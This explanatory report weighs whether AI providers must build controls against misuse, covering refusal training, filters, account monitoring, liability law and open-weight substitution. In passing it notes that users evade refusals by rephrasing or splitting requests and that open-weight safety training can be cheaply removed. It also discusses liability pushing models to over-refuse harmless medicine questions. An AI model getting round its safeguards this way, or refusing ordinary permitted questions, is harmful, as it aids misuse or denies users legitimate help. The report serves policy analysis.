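# Should AI Developers Build In Barriers to Misuse? The Dual-Use Product Argument and the Surveillance Objection

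## The question and the controls at issue

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, sound or code in answer to a request. Most people use them through a company's website or app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok. A model that can draft a letter for a landlord can also draft one for a fraudster, and the company rarely knows who is typing. People disagree over whether companies must build technical barriers against users who mean harm, or whether the blame for misuse belongs to the user. They also disagree over the drawbacks of such barriers, since some work only if the company monitors what its users do.

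### Terms

A provider is a company that develops a model or offers it to users, and can change how the model behaves. Other businesses, such as cloud hosts, app stores and firms that build a model into their own products, often stand between the developer and the public. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, recommends actions for each of them but focuses on the original developer, who has the most insight into the model and can act earliest.

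A person misuses a model when they use it to cause harm or break the law. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. A chatbot that tells a patient to take the wrong dose is faulty, but nobody has misused it. Anderljung and Hazell admit that what counts as harm is a political matter, and they consider only cases that large parts of society would call harmful.

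The official meaning of "dual-use" has almost no role in this dispute. US export rules, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, define a dual-use item as one that has civil applications as well as applications in the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. A looser sense covers any technology that people can use for good or ill. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, find that sense too broad to be useful, because it includes a kitchen knife. One criterion they propose instead is a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. US policy added the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) noted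 that "dual-use" had no standard definition for AI.

In this report, a dual-use product is one that has substantial lawful uses but can also be used to cause harm. It doesn't need a military use, so an image editor qualifies. DeepNude, an app built to make clothed people in pictures appear nude, arguably doesn't qualify because it has little lawful use.

"Knowing misuse" is ambiguous too. Someone who orders a fake bank email to steal passwords knows that the use is harmful, while the provider may know nothing about it. Here the phrase refers to the user's intention, and "misuse known to the provider" refers to the company's knowledge. That knowledge can be general or particular. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives a figure of 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, so the company knows in general that many people break its rules. (The figure is not a measure of misuse,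 because the rules also cover which regions Claude serves.) Particular knowledge would be knowing that one customer is currently running a fraud, and much of the argument about blame depends on whether a provider has such knowledge or could easily get it.

### Two requests

Two requests are used here as test cases. In the first, a user uploads a photograph of a clothed colleague and asks the model to remove the clothes. This is nudification, in which software makes a realistic image of an identifiable person appear to show intimate parts that the original did not. The harm is visible in the output, because anyone who compares the two pictures can see what the software did, though not whether the colleague agreed to it.

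In the other, a user asks for a persuasive email from a bank, urging customers to follow a link and confirm their details. A bank's marketing department might want such an email, but so might a thief engaged in phishing, which means posing as a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money. Anderljung and Hazell point out that text for spear phishing, the version tailored to a chosen victim, is hard to tell from an ordinary marketing message. The wording may be identical, and whether it does harm depends on the sender's purpose.

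### The controls, in the order in which they act

No single control stops misuse reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks and safeguards, notes that users can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and concludes that some harms may call for several layers of safeguards. These layers differ in what they do and in how much the provider must learn about the user.

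Developers can filter training data, removing material so that the model never learns from it. For example, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training set for its image generator, DALL-E 2, and the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0, a rival, removed sexual content from theirs. Filtering makes the photograph request harder to fulfil, because a model trained on few images of naked bodies draws them badly. It is less suited to the email request, because making a model bad at phishing would require removing ordinary commercial prose, which would make the model bad at writing that as well. Clifford observes in *Preventing AI Misuse* that developers can apply this method only before training.

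The next control is trained refusal. After the main training, the developer trains the model further on examples and scored answers until it declines harmful requests. The method's weakness is that the model has to infer the user's intention from the wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two versions of a question about igniting a firework compound. The model answered fully when the question was phrased like a technical exercise but refused when it opened by asking how to light the compound at a distance, although both versions sought the same information.

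Their remedy, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to assess the answer rather than the person asking. In training, each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. A very useful answer that seriously breaks the policy has *s* = 0, so its reward is 0. A safe answer that gives only general guidance might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6, well above that of a bare refusal, which helps nobody. On about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic, models trained this way answered ambiguous requests more safely than models given refusal training, and openly malicious requests about as safely. But the inconsistency remains. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on matched versions of the same task with different stated intentions and found that minor paraphrases could still reverse a model's behaviour.

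A model trained to refuse misuse can base its decision only on what is in the conversation. Anthropic concedes in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 that the model "typically can't verify who it is speaking with". This hardly matters for the photograph, because the model can refuse based on the request alone, but it matters a great deal for the email. Scoring the output does not help when an honest user and a criminal would receive the same email, so the model will probably write it unless the user reveals a criminal purpose.

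Filters on requests and outputs are separate checks that run alongside the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers built from versions of Claude that detect particular kinds of violation during a conversation. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Anthropic also compares the digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material.

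The simplest version is a stateless filter, which checks one request or one output and keeps no record of the user. It suits the photograph well because it needs only the upload and the result, though how accurately filters work in practice is a separate matter. The email contains little for such a filter to detect. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that filters also check the conversation history, since a user may spread a harmful purpose over several messages. A filter that does this must keep a record of at least the current conversation.

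Providers can also limit who may use a capability. *Navigating Dual-Use*, the security company Irregular's guide to handling requests about hacking, lists five responses, from most to least permissive: allow, allow and monitor, allow after verification, refuse and monitor, and refuse. Verification can mean a phone number or a full identity check. It lets a registered security firm get help that an anonymous newcomer would not, but it requires the provider to know who the user is.

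Neither test case fits this control well. With the photograph, checking the user's passport does not establish the identity or consent of the woman pictured, which is what matters. With the email, Irregular's reasoning counts against strict checks. It would reserve verification for expert techniques, because basic knowledge is useful to many people and easy to find elsewhere, and writing a plausible business letter is a basic skill.

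Account-level monitoring links a user's requests over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a single message may look harmless even when it belongs to a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. Automated systems flag an account or conversation. Trained staff then review the exchange, its context and any relevant behaviour over time, and dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. For heavy traffic, Anthropic uses a method it calls hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for signs of problems across the account.

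Monitoring is the first of these controls that can detect the email thief. A single message in one bank's name is not evidence of phishing, but forty messages in the names of six banks, followed by a request for a copy of a login page, strongly suggest it. A trainer who runs phishing drills for companies might leave the same trail, which is one reason for human review. Monitoring adds less against the photograph, though it catches the user who keeps rewording the request until one version gets through. In both cases the provider needs a history of the user's requests, but how much of it the provider must keep, and for how long, is in dispute.

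The last control is reporting to the authorities. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, including scams and fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and mentions sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. A report that no one has asked for is a proactive referral. A useful referral has to identify a real person, and someone at the company must first have judged that person's private words. OpenAI wrote its threshold with violence in mind, so neither test case would ordinarily meet it.

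Most of the controls on this list require the provider to run the model on its own machines. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. Users can often switch off its filters by changing a few lines of code, and Clifford cites a study in which researchers undid the refusal training of several of Meta's Llama models for under $200. Data filtering is harder to undo, because the user would have to teach the model what it never learned.

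### Three positions

Those who say that providers must build in controls argue first that providers can do things others cannot. A provider can change the model, act before anyone is hurt, and reach every user with one change. The victim in the photograph can do nothing until the image exists. Anderljung and Hazell hold that restrictions on a model's capabilities are warranted when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. They accept that nearly every restriction also prevents some legitimate use, and call this the misuse-use tradeoff.

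On the opposing view, the maker of a general-purpose product supplies a capability, and the person who chooses to use it for harm should bear the moral blame and legal punishment. Grinbaum and Adomaitis write that it would be "very strange" to hold a knife's manufacturer responsible for knife crime, but they do not extend the point to language models, whose development they would place under the kind of oversight that biologists have for dangerous research. A provider that takes the opposing view can still forbid misuse in its terms of service and leave enforcement to the courts.

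The surveillance objection concerns how developers prevent misuse. Controls that need no information about the user fail on the email, and the control with the best chance of catching it requires the company to keep and examine what people write. Many users tell a chatbot things they would not tell a colleague. According to the objection, a provider that must find the few users who mean harm has to watch everyone, and some of what it sees will go to the police. Supporters of controls concede part of this. NIST, for example, lists reduced user privacy among the possible drawbacks of safeguards. The objection is much weaker against a stateless filter on images, so a person can consistently demand that filter and oppose monitoring people who write emails.

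### What a provider ought to do, what the law should require, what it must pay for

What a provider ought to do is an ethical question, and so far companies have answered much of it for themselves in voluntary safety frameworks. Those frameworks concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they give less emphasis to non-consensual intimate imagery, so a company could keep every promise in its framework and still let users turn a photograph of a colleague into a fake nude.

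Asking what the law should require means asking which rules the state should enforce on everyone. Minnesota, for example, bans websites, apps and other services from allowing users to nudify a real person's likeness (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt*, 2026). Lawmakers passed the ban by 197 votes to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI sued, arguing that it already prohibits users from making nude deepfakes without the subject's consent and that the law would abridge its users' freedom of speech (MPR News, 2026). Someone could think that xAI ought to block every such image and still oppose the statute, for instance because it might also restrict lawful art.

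A provider's current legal liability depends on the statutes in force and on how courts apply older doctrines, such as contributory liability, meaning responsibility for helping or encouraging another person's wrong. The Minnesota ban carries a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use and lets the people depicted sue for damages. A federal district court twice refused to block the ban, but CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reported that an appeals court had put it on hold. The hold changes what xAI risks paying under the statute, but it does not settle whether Minnesota was right to pass the law or whether a provider that can recognise such an image ought to let its model produce one.

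## The case for requiring built-in controls

People who want the law to require built-in controls argue that the provider can foresee the misuse, can reduce it at less cost than the victim or the police, and has little financial reason to do so unless someone makes it pay. They also argue that for some harms, punishing the user afterwards comes too late. They do not have to claim that providers wish anyone harm. Each of these premises holds for only some kinds of misuse, which is why the photograph of the colleague and the bank email lead to different conclusions.

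### The premises

In US tort law, which lets injured people sue those who wronged them, a third person's crime may break the link between a company's carelessness and the injury. Courts now tend to accept that excuse only if the company could not have foreseen the crime. Because AI companies warn that people may misuse their models, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that many courts will plausibly hear claims over such misuse. In its example, a company releases a powerful model without studying how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) argues that sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people, are now too common for companies to call the victims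 unforeseeable, whatever the companies could have imagined at first. It compares such a company to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and is liable for the shooting even though a child pulled the trigger.

The comparison to a loaded gun in a playground makes the argument look stronger than it is. A gun has no lawful use there, but a general-purpose model has many, and a provider that expects some users to commit fraud still doesn't know which requests are fraudulent. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts apply foreseeability loosely and have sometimes shielded gun makers from liability for misuse that anyone could have predicted. Foreseeing misuse gives a provider reason to consider precautions, but whether it must take a particular one depends on how much of a burden the precaution is and whether someone else could prevent the misuse more easily.

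Economists of law say that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party able to prevent the harm at least expense. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues think this is the developer, who can change the tool itself, whereas educating users would never end. They seem right about the photograph, since the colleague can do nothing beforehand and the police would have to trace each anonymous creator separately. For the email, however, Anderljung and Hazell suspect that the most effective defences against spear phishing are at the receiving end, where a mail service can detect that a sender's address imitates one in the recipient's contact list. This check works whether or not a machine wrote the message. If they are right, the cheapest cost avoider for phishing may be the mail provider.

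Society usually responds to deliberate harm by punishing it afterward, as Anderljung and Hazell concede. This works badly when nobody can find the offender or the offender has no money to pay damages. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues expect one of these problems to arise with most people who make sexual deepfakes, many of whom are teenagers. Even if a court punishes the creator of such an image, it cannot recall every copy. Punishment is close to useless for the gravest harms, such as a chemical attack, because it would do little for the victims. In 2021 two researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to search for poisons. Running on an old laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules within a few hours, including some it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons.

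The remaining premise is that providers will spend less on preventing misuse than the harm would justify, because they earn money from each request and, unless they are liable, pay nothing when an answer harms a stranger. As a remedy, Anderljung and Hazell point to a US federal statute that lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. Reputation also gives companies some incentive, even without a law. OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data of DALL-E 2, so Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues go too far when they write that the manufacturers build in no safety measures at all. But reputation matters most when the people harmed are a company's customers, and the woman in the photograph is not a customer. Competition weakens the incentive further. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that carelessness at one company could spread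 by giving its rivals less reason to be careful.

### Where to interrupt a misuse

Anderljung and Hazell gave an early and full statement of the case in 2023. They describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the capabilities they need, commits the misuse and causes harm, and society responds. An intervention can act on the capabilities, limit the harm after the misuse, or improve the response. In the case of the photograph, the provider can block the edit, a social network can detect and remove the image, and a prosecutor can charge the person who made it.

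Controls built into a model restrict its capabilities, which Anderljung and Hazell call "often a blunt tool". Later interventions can take more facts into account, including what the user made and what they did with it. Someone who asks how to break into a network may be a thief or the network's own security officer, and the model's developer often lacks the context to tell. Anderljung and Hazell therefore generally prefer to intervene later, but they list exceptions that society already accepts, such as drones that stop at the edge of a forbidden zone and controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons.

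Their conditions for restricting a capability include high potential harm, either relative to the tool's benefits or in absolute terms. DeepNude's harm outweighs its benefits, so a restriction that destroys the tool's whole value is welcome. Novel toxins could cause such severe harm that even a very useful drug-discovery program warrants expensive safeguards.

Some restrictions make misuse easier to detect or trace without limiting what the AI can do. A provider might put an invisible watermark in every image so that social networks can recognise it, or make text traceable to the user who generated it if the police present a warrant. Anderljung and Hazell favour such measures because they place almost no burden on legitimate users, but admit that a determined user could defeat a text watermark.

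To weigh a restriction they propose multiplying two ratios, which together express the misuse-use tradeoff:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught use)

A product above 1 means that the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys. (One sentence in their paper defines targetedness the other way up; the equation is the version that fits their argument.)

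### A worked example

Anderljung and Hazell left measuring the real tradeoffs to later research, so the following example uses invented figures. A provider receives 1,000,000 legitimate requests a year, each worth $2 to society, and 100 misuses, each causing $5,000 of harm. A filter would wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate requests and stop 60 of the misuses. It would cost 30,000 × $2 = $60,000 in lost value and prevent 60 × $5,000 = $300,000 of harm, a net gain of $240,000.

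The ratios lead to the same conclusion. The misuses do $500,000 of harm and the legitimate uses create $2,000,000 of value, so the value ratio is 0.25. The filter catches 60% of misuses and 3% of legitimate uses, so the targetedness ratio is 20, assuming a refusal eliminates all of the harm or value of that use. The product of the two ratios is 5, which matches the $300,000 of harm prevented divided by the $60,000 of legitimate value lost.

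A filter can be worth having even if it refuses 500 innocent requests for every misuse it stops. Anderljung and Hazell predicted that filters on the wording of image requests would produce many more false positives than true ones, blocking "breast stroke" while letting through a horse lying in "red liquid". Where misuse is rare, nearly any filter will produce mostly false positives. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how much harm each wrong refusal does and how much each correct one prevents.

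The example also shows why a provider might not install the filter. Suppose it earns 10 cents a request, or $100,000 a year, and its users get the rest of the value. The filter would cost the provider $3,000 in revenue plus the engineers' fees, and it would gain nothing from the $300,000 of harm prevented.

### Making the manufacturer pay

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would change that calculation through products liability, the branch of US tort law under which a commercial seller is liable for harm caused by a defective product. They prefer this to suing users or social networks because most users are hard to find or cannot pay, and Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects the networks that host deepfakes from liability for what other people post.

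They consider a design defective if it lacks a safety measure that would have been worth its cost. They apply this test to software that lets anyone create sexual deepfakes of real people instantly, anonymously and without trace. One remedy is to stop the software from depicting identifiable people in sexual images, for instance by generating such images only from written descriptions, not uploaded photographs. Another is to make each image traceable to its creator. They would accept either, or possibly demand both, but would require neither for harmless images such as an avocado-shaped armchair. If a deepfake still hurt someone, a company that had built in the safeguards would owe nothing, while one that had not could have to compensate the victim or hand over profits. Those profits would be either the money it saved by skipping the safeguards or, on a harsher view, everything it earned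 from the unsafe product.

The ban on uploaded photographs would block the request about the colleague, and a filter that keeps no data between requests could enforce it without knowing anything about the user. Traceability requires much more, because catching the person who made an image depends on information about the user. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest recording internet addresses or requiring registered accounts, and mention government identity documents as a further possibility. They also cite with approval the company Synthesia, which keeps a record of every video its users generate.

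Product-liability claims face several legal obstacles. An influential restatement of American law defines a product as tangible property, although in 2025 a federal court in Florida treated Character.AI's companion chatbot app as a product. A defendant will argue that the user, not the company, caused the harm. Courts also seldom award damages for emotional injury without a physical one, because they fear endless claims. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues reply that only the person depicted could sue, which would limit the number of claims. That is a good reason for courts to relax the rule, but they may not. Plaintiffs are already bringing product-liability claims against xAI.

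Their proposal is deliberately narrow. They doubt that it would cover political deepfakes, which harm democracy more than any particular plaintiff and give defendants strong free-speech defences. It also fits phishing poorly, because victims typically lose money and US tort law offers limited protection against purely financial loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that promising immunity to companies that meet a fixed standard weakens their incentive to exceed it, in an industry where safety methods are still young.

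### Negligence or strict liability

Products liability is partly strict, so a company may have to pay no matter how careful it was. Under ordinary negligence law, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main rule for developers of general-purpose models, and their misuse is central to the article's argument.

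He imagines one model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a crypto wallet, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to far more computers. Strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases merely because it released a useful tool, and he expects virtually every court to refuse to impose it. The maker of a general model also has trouble insuring against misuse because, unlike the maker of a narrow system such as a diagnostic program, it cannot list most of the ways people might abuse its product.

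His deeper objection concerns benefits that the developer does not capture. The invented provider earns $100,000 a year from a service worth $2,000,000 to society. With the filter installed, 40 misuses still get through and do $200,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the provider owes $200,000 but has only $97,000 of revenue, so it closes, even though the filtered service creates $1,940,000 of value. Under negligence, if a court judges the filter to be reasonable care, the provider owes nothing for those 40 misuses. Without the filter, it could owe $300,000 for the 60 misuses that the filter would have stopped, so it installs the filter and stays open.

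The 40 victims, however, bear their own losses. An English court made the case for such victims in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), saying that a person who uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage, and that if the earnings will not cover it, the machine should no longer be used. In a modern version of this argument, advocates of strict liability propose that the government subsidise beneficial activities while tort law charges them for all the harm they do. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how a provider makes its model behave. For example, a provider that must pay whenever someone uses an answer about safe doses of a common medicine for self-harm will make its model refuse such questions far too often, however generously the state supports the company. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would correct this, and no legislature is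 likely to design one.

Others want strict liability only for abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new pathogens. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues for strict liability and wider punitive damages because current law requires proof of negligence and greatly limits when courts can award punitive damages. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. An AI that can run a cyberattack unaided is plainly dangerous, but the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code is a matter of degree, and defenders need it as much as attackers do. This objection seems weaker for pathogens than for hacking, since far fewer honest users need help designing pathogens.

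Ramakrishnan calls the view that providers should never be liable for foreseeable misuse indefensible, but he would let judges dismiss weak claims early so that the threat of litigation doesn't suppress useful answers. He leaves open exactly when providers should be liable. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page lists him as one of two reporters on an American Law Institute project on the same subject, so judges looking for guidance may encounter his view.

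Liability of either kind may discourage a company from investigating how people might misuse its model, because the investigation creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. Damages also cannot deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would cost more than it owns. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the companies most eager to release may be those with the most unreasonable confidence in their own safety. These points favour rules that apply before release, such as mandatory testing, and both articles conclude that lawsuits can supplement such rules but cannot replace them.

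### Displacement

These calculations all assume that users give up when the filter blocks them. Some will switch to a rival with weaker safeguards, and others to an open-weight model, including versions with the safeguards already removed. If 80% of the blocked misusers in the example succeed elsewhere, the filter prevents 12 misuses instead of 60. The benefit falls to $60,000, which equals the filter's cost, so the ratio of benefit to cost is 1 instead of 5.

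Honest users also switch to other models, which reduces the harm the filter does. A wrongly refused request is only a nuisance if another model answers it. The result also depends on how bad each misuse is. The variations below use the same invented figures.

| Who succeeds elsewhere | Harm prevented | Legitimate value lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $300,000 | $60,000 | $240,000 |
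| 80% of blocked misusers | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| 80% of blocked misusers and 80% of wrongly refused users | $60,000 | $12,000 | $48,000 |
| 80% of blocked misusers, where each misuse does $50,000 of harm | $600,000 | $60,000 | $540,000 |

So the objection is strongest when controls target moderate harms and when criminals can find substitutes more easily than honest people can. Many potential substitutes are available. *Beyond the Binary (2026)* reports that Hugging Face, the main repository for published models, hosts more than 200,000 that generate text. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best published models trailed the leading closed ones in general capability by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than it had measured the previous October.

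The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it could find in July 2026. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on narrow tasks and one released seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. But the gap has not shrunk steadily, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of six to seven months for the successor, GLM-5.3, as of October 2026. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private tests, which developers cannot train for.

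These lags matter for abilities at the frontier. If only the newest closed models can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, controls on those models give defenders perhaps half a year to repair their systems. But neither the email nor the photograph requires a frontier model. In 2018 researchers built SNAP_R, a program based on a far simpler language model, which sent phishing tweets tailored to their targets. In a small experiment, people clicked on its links about as often as on links in tweets written by a human. A thief who wants a plausible letter from a bank could use an older model just as well as the latest one.

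Blocked users may not all switch to a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay? (2026)* models the effects of keeping weights private, and distinguishes the lag between releases, the time a given person takes to find a substitute, and the attacks or defences that result. A criminal with technical friends may switch in an afternoon, while a hospital's security team, bound by purchasing rules, might wait months for an approved alternative. The restriction would then delay the wrong party, and comparing release dates would not reveal it.

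### Friction and duties at release

Users can respond to controls by moving to a company with weaker ones, which is partly a reason for legislation. If controls are voluntary, careful providers lose customers to careless ones, and Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues worry that firms will emerge to cater to people who want to make harmful deepfakes. A rule that binds every provider in a market removes the nearest substitutes at once, though users can still turn to companies abroad and open-weight models.

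Supporters of controls rely mainly on friction, meaning small obstacles, to stop people who are not determined to misuse AI. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues expect that even slight extra effort would deter the large majority of people who make sexual deepfakes, because most act casually and without much thought. They do not expect to eradicate the images, but they hope that once these become rarer, people will again see making them as shameful. They do not measure how many people would stop, but the general idea has some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the removal of a model from popular hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although copies survive elsewhere. For spammers, who are hardly casual, Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies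 did not invest in filtering it.

The displacement rate should be lower for impulsive misuse than for organised crime. A teenager who could make a fake nude image of a classmate with an app already on his phone may not bother to install and run a model himself if the app refuses. A professional thief will spend an afternoon doing so because his income depends on it. On this reasoning, a filter on images would be worthwhile even where one on business letters achieves little. A nudification website that anyone can find by searching would narrow the difference, so the filter is worth more if the law also reaches such sites.

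The obvious time to impose a duty on developers of open-weight models is just before release, because afterwards they cannot recall the weights or make people install a correction. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest duties to test a model for misuse, to deliberate properly before publishing it, and to protect the weights of dangerous models from theft. Negligence law could enforce these duties even when a developer gives its model away. Products liability may not cover that case because it focuses on commercial sale.

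Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose a lighter duty, which a developer would meet by publishing the model under a licence that forbids users to remove the safeguards. Users who removed them would be responsible for the results. A licence will not deter someone planning a crime, so the safeguards themselves have to prevent misuse. Filtering the training data is harder to undo than the other controls. It gives more protection where the filtered material is scarce, as with specialist knowledge about pathogens, than against nudification, because pictures of naked bodies are widely available, and it gives no protection against phishing.

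If developers had to consider only the risk added by each release, the general level of danger could still rise by small steps. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management (2026)* describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, but open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well. A developer in that position can say that its release adds little to the danger, and the next developer can then point to that release and say the same.

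A duty that ignored substitutes would go wrong in the other direction. Ramakrishnan expects that once many models can help attackers, publishing another may help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can study it and use it to find their own weaknesses. He also describes a staged release in which the operators of critical infrastructure receive a model before the public does. A lag of several months between closed and open models leaves time for this. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* would require anyone judging a release to name the groups it affects, the substitutes available to each, and what protection defenders can have in place and by when.

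## The argument that responsibility lies with the user of a dual-use product

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026) reported that prosecutors had reviewed chat logs between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, who faces murder charges over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and wounded six. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given factual answers available in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, the company also called ChatGPT "a general-purpose tool" with hundreds of millions of daily users.

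Spelled out in full, the defence runs like this:

1. The product has substantial lawful uses.
2. The harm results from the free choice of a user who knows better.
3. The maker neither intends nor encourages that choice.
4. Makers of other dual-use products do not have to prevent misuse.
5. So a model provider does not have to prevent it either.

The argument's conclusion is ambiguous. The strong form is that a provider has no duty to prevent misuse at all, so it could offer an image model that makes fake nudes of a user's colleagues on request. The weak form is only that a provider has no duty to prevent every misuse, which hardly anyone disputes. Someone can easily argue for the weak form and then claim the strong one. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), writes that a model's creator cannot ensure that nobody ever uses the model for harm, any more than the developer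 of a web browser or a calculator could. That is true, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but it doesn't settle whether the creator should stop the misuse that it can stop.

### The grounds for the argument

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) makes the best argument based on the value of general-purpose tools. He compares AI to the railway, the electricity grid and the telephone network. A person who loses money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer misuses the electricity. These technologies have so many uses that no company could afford to pay for all the harmful ones, because it would be paying for "the negative externalities of civilization itself".

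Ball thinks the problem is worse for AI because courts ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and nearly every human wrong involves some intelligence. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. If the seller were liable for everything drinkers later did with their minds, nobody would sell the water. He also expects injured people to sue the richest company rather than the guiltiest one. For example, Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, worried observers because it had few safeguards. It ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and Ball thinks Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit regardless of its share of the blame. Howard adds that liability would leave general-purpose tools to big businesses with large legal teams. He would regulate risky applications, such as those in healthcare, instead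 of the models.

Personal responsibility is the more intuitive reason. It seems fair to blame the bank email on the thief, who knew what it was for and chose to send it.

Requiring providers to prevent misuse also raises a concern about private power, because each provider must decide what counts as misuse for everyone who uses its model. A novelist who wants a convincing poisoning scene, or a historian who wants help with extremist propaganda, cannot vote to change the policy. This is a good reason to keep the duty narrow and let legislatures define it, since a statute that names one forbidden act gives a company less discretion than a general instruction to prevent harm.

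The argument has had official support. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress bar states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, and from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything lawful without AI. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, compares the proposed shield to the statutory defences that protect American gun manufacturers. But the White House accepts only the weak conclusion, since it would require services likely to attract minors to include features that reduce sexual exploitation and self-harm.

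Some members of Congress have since proposed placing more responsibility on developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that another draft, from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

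### The free-speech argument

Tone (2026) wrote *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* for FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. He starts from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court treated an award of damages for speech as an exercise of state power that the First Amendment limits. An AI developer cannot read every answer before a user sees it, as a newspaper can read every sentence before printing it, so a developer that fears lawsuits has to restrict answers broadly and may block whole subjects. Tone expects practical questions to be the first that developers block, such as which chemicals are safe for cleaning a bathroom or how to fix a leaking roof, because people act on the answers and sometimes get hurt. He cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

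Tone's main precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Two people picked and ate mushrooms that an encyclopedia described as safe, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable. It reasoned that the printed book is a product but the ideas in it are not. Tone gives the example of a book whose binding explodes. The injured reader could sue over the binding, but not over bad advice on the page. He argues that cars differ from ideas because a buyer cannot inspect an accelerator pedal, whereas a reader can weigh what a book says and ignore it.

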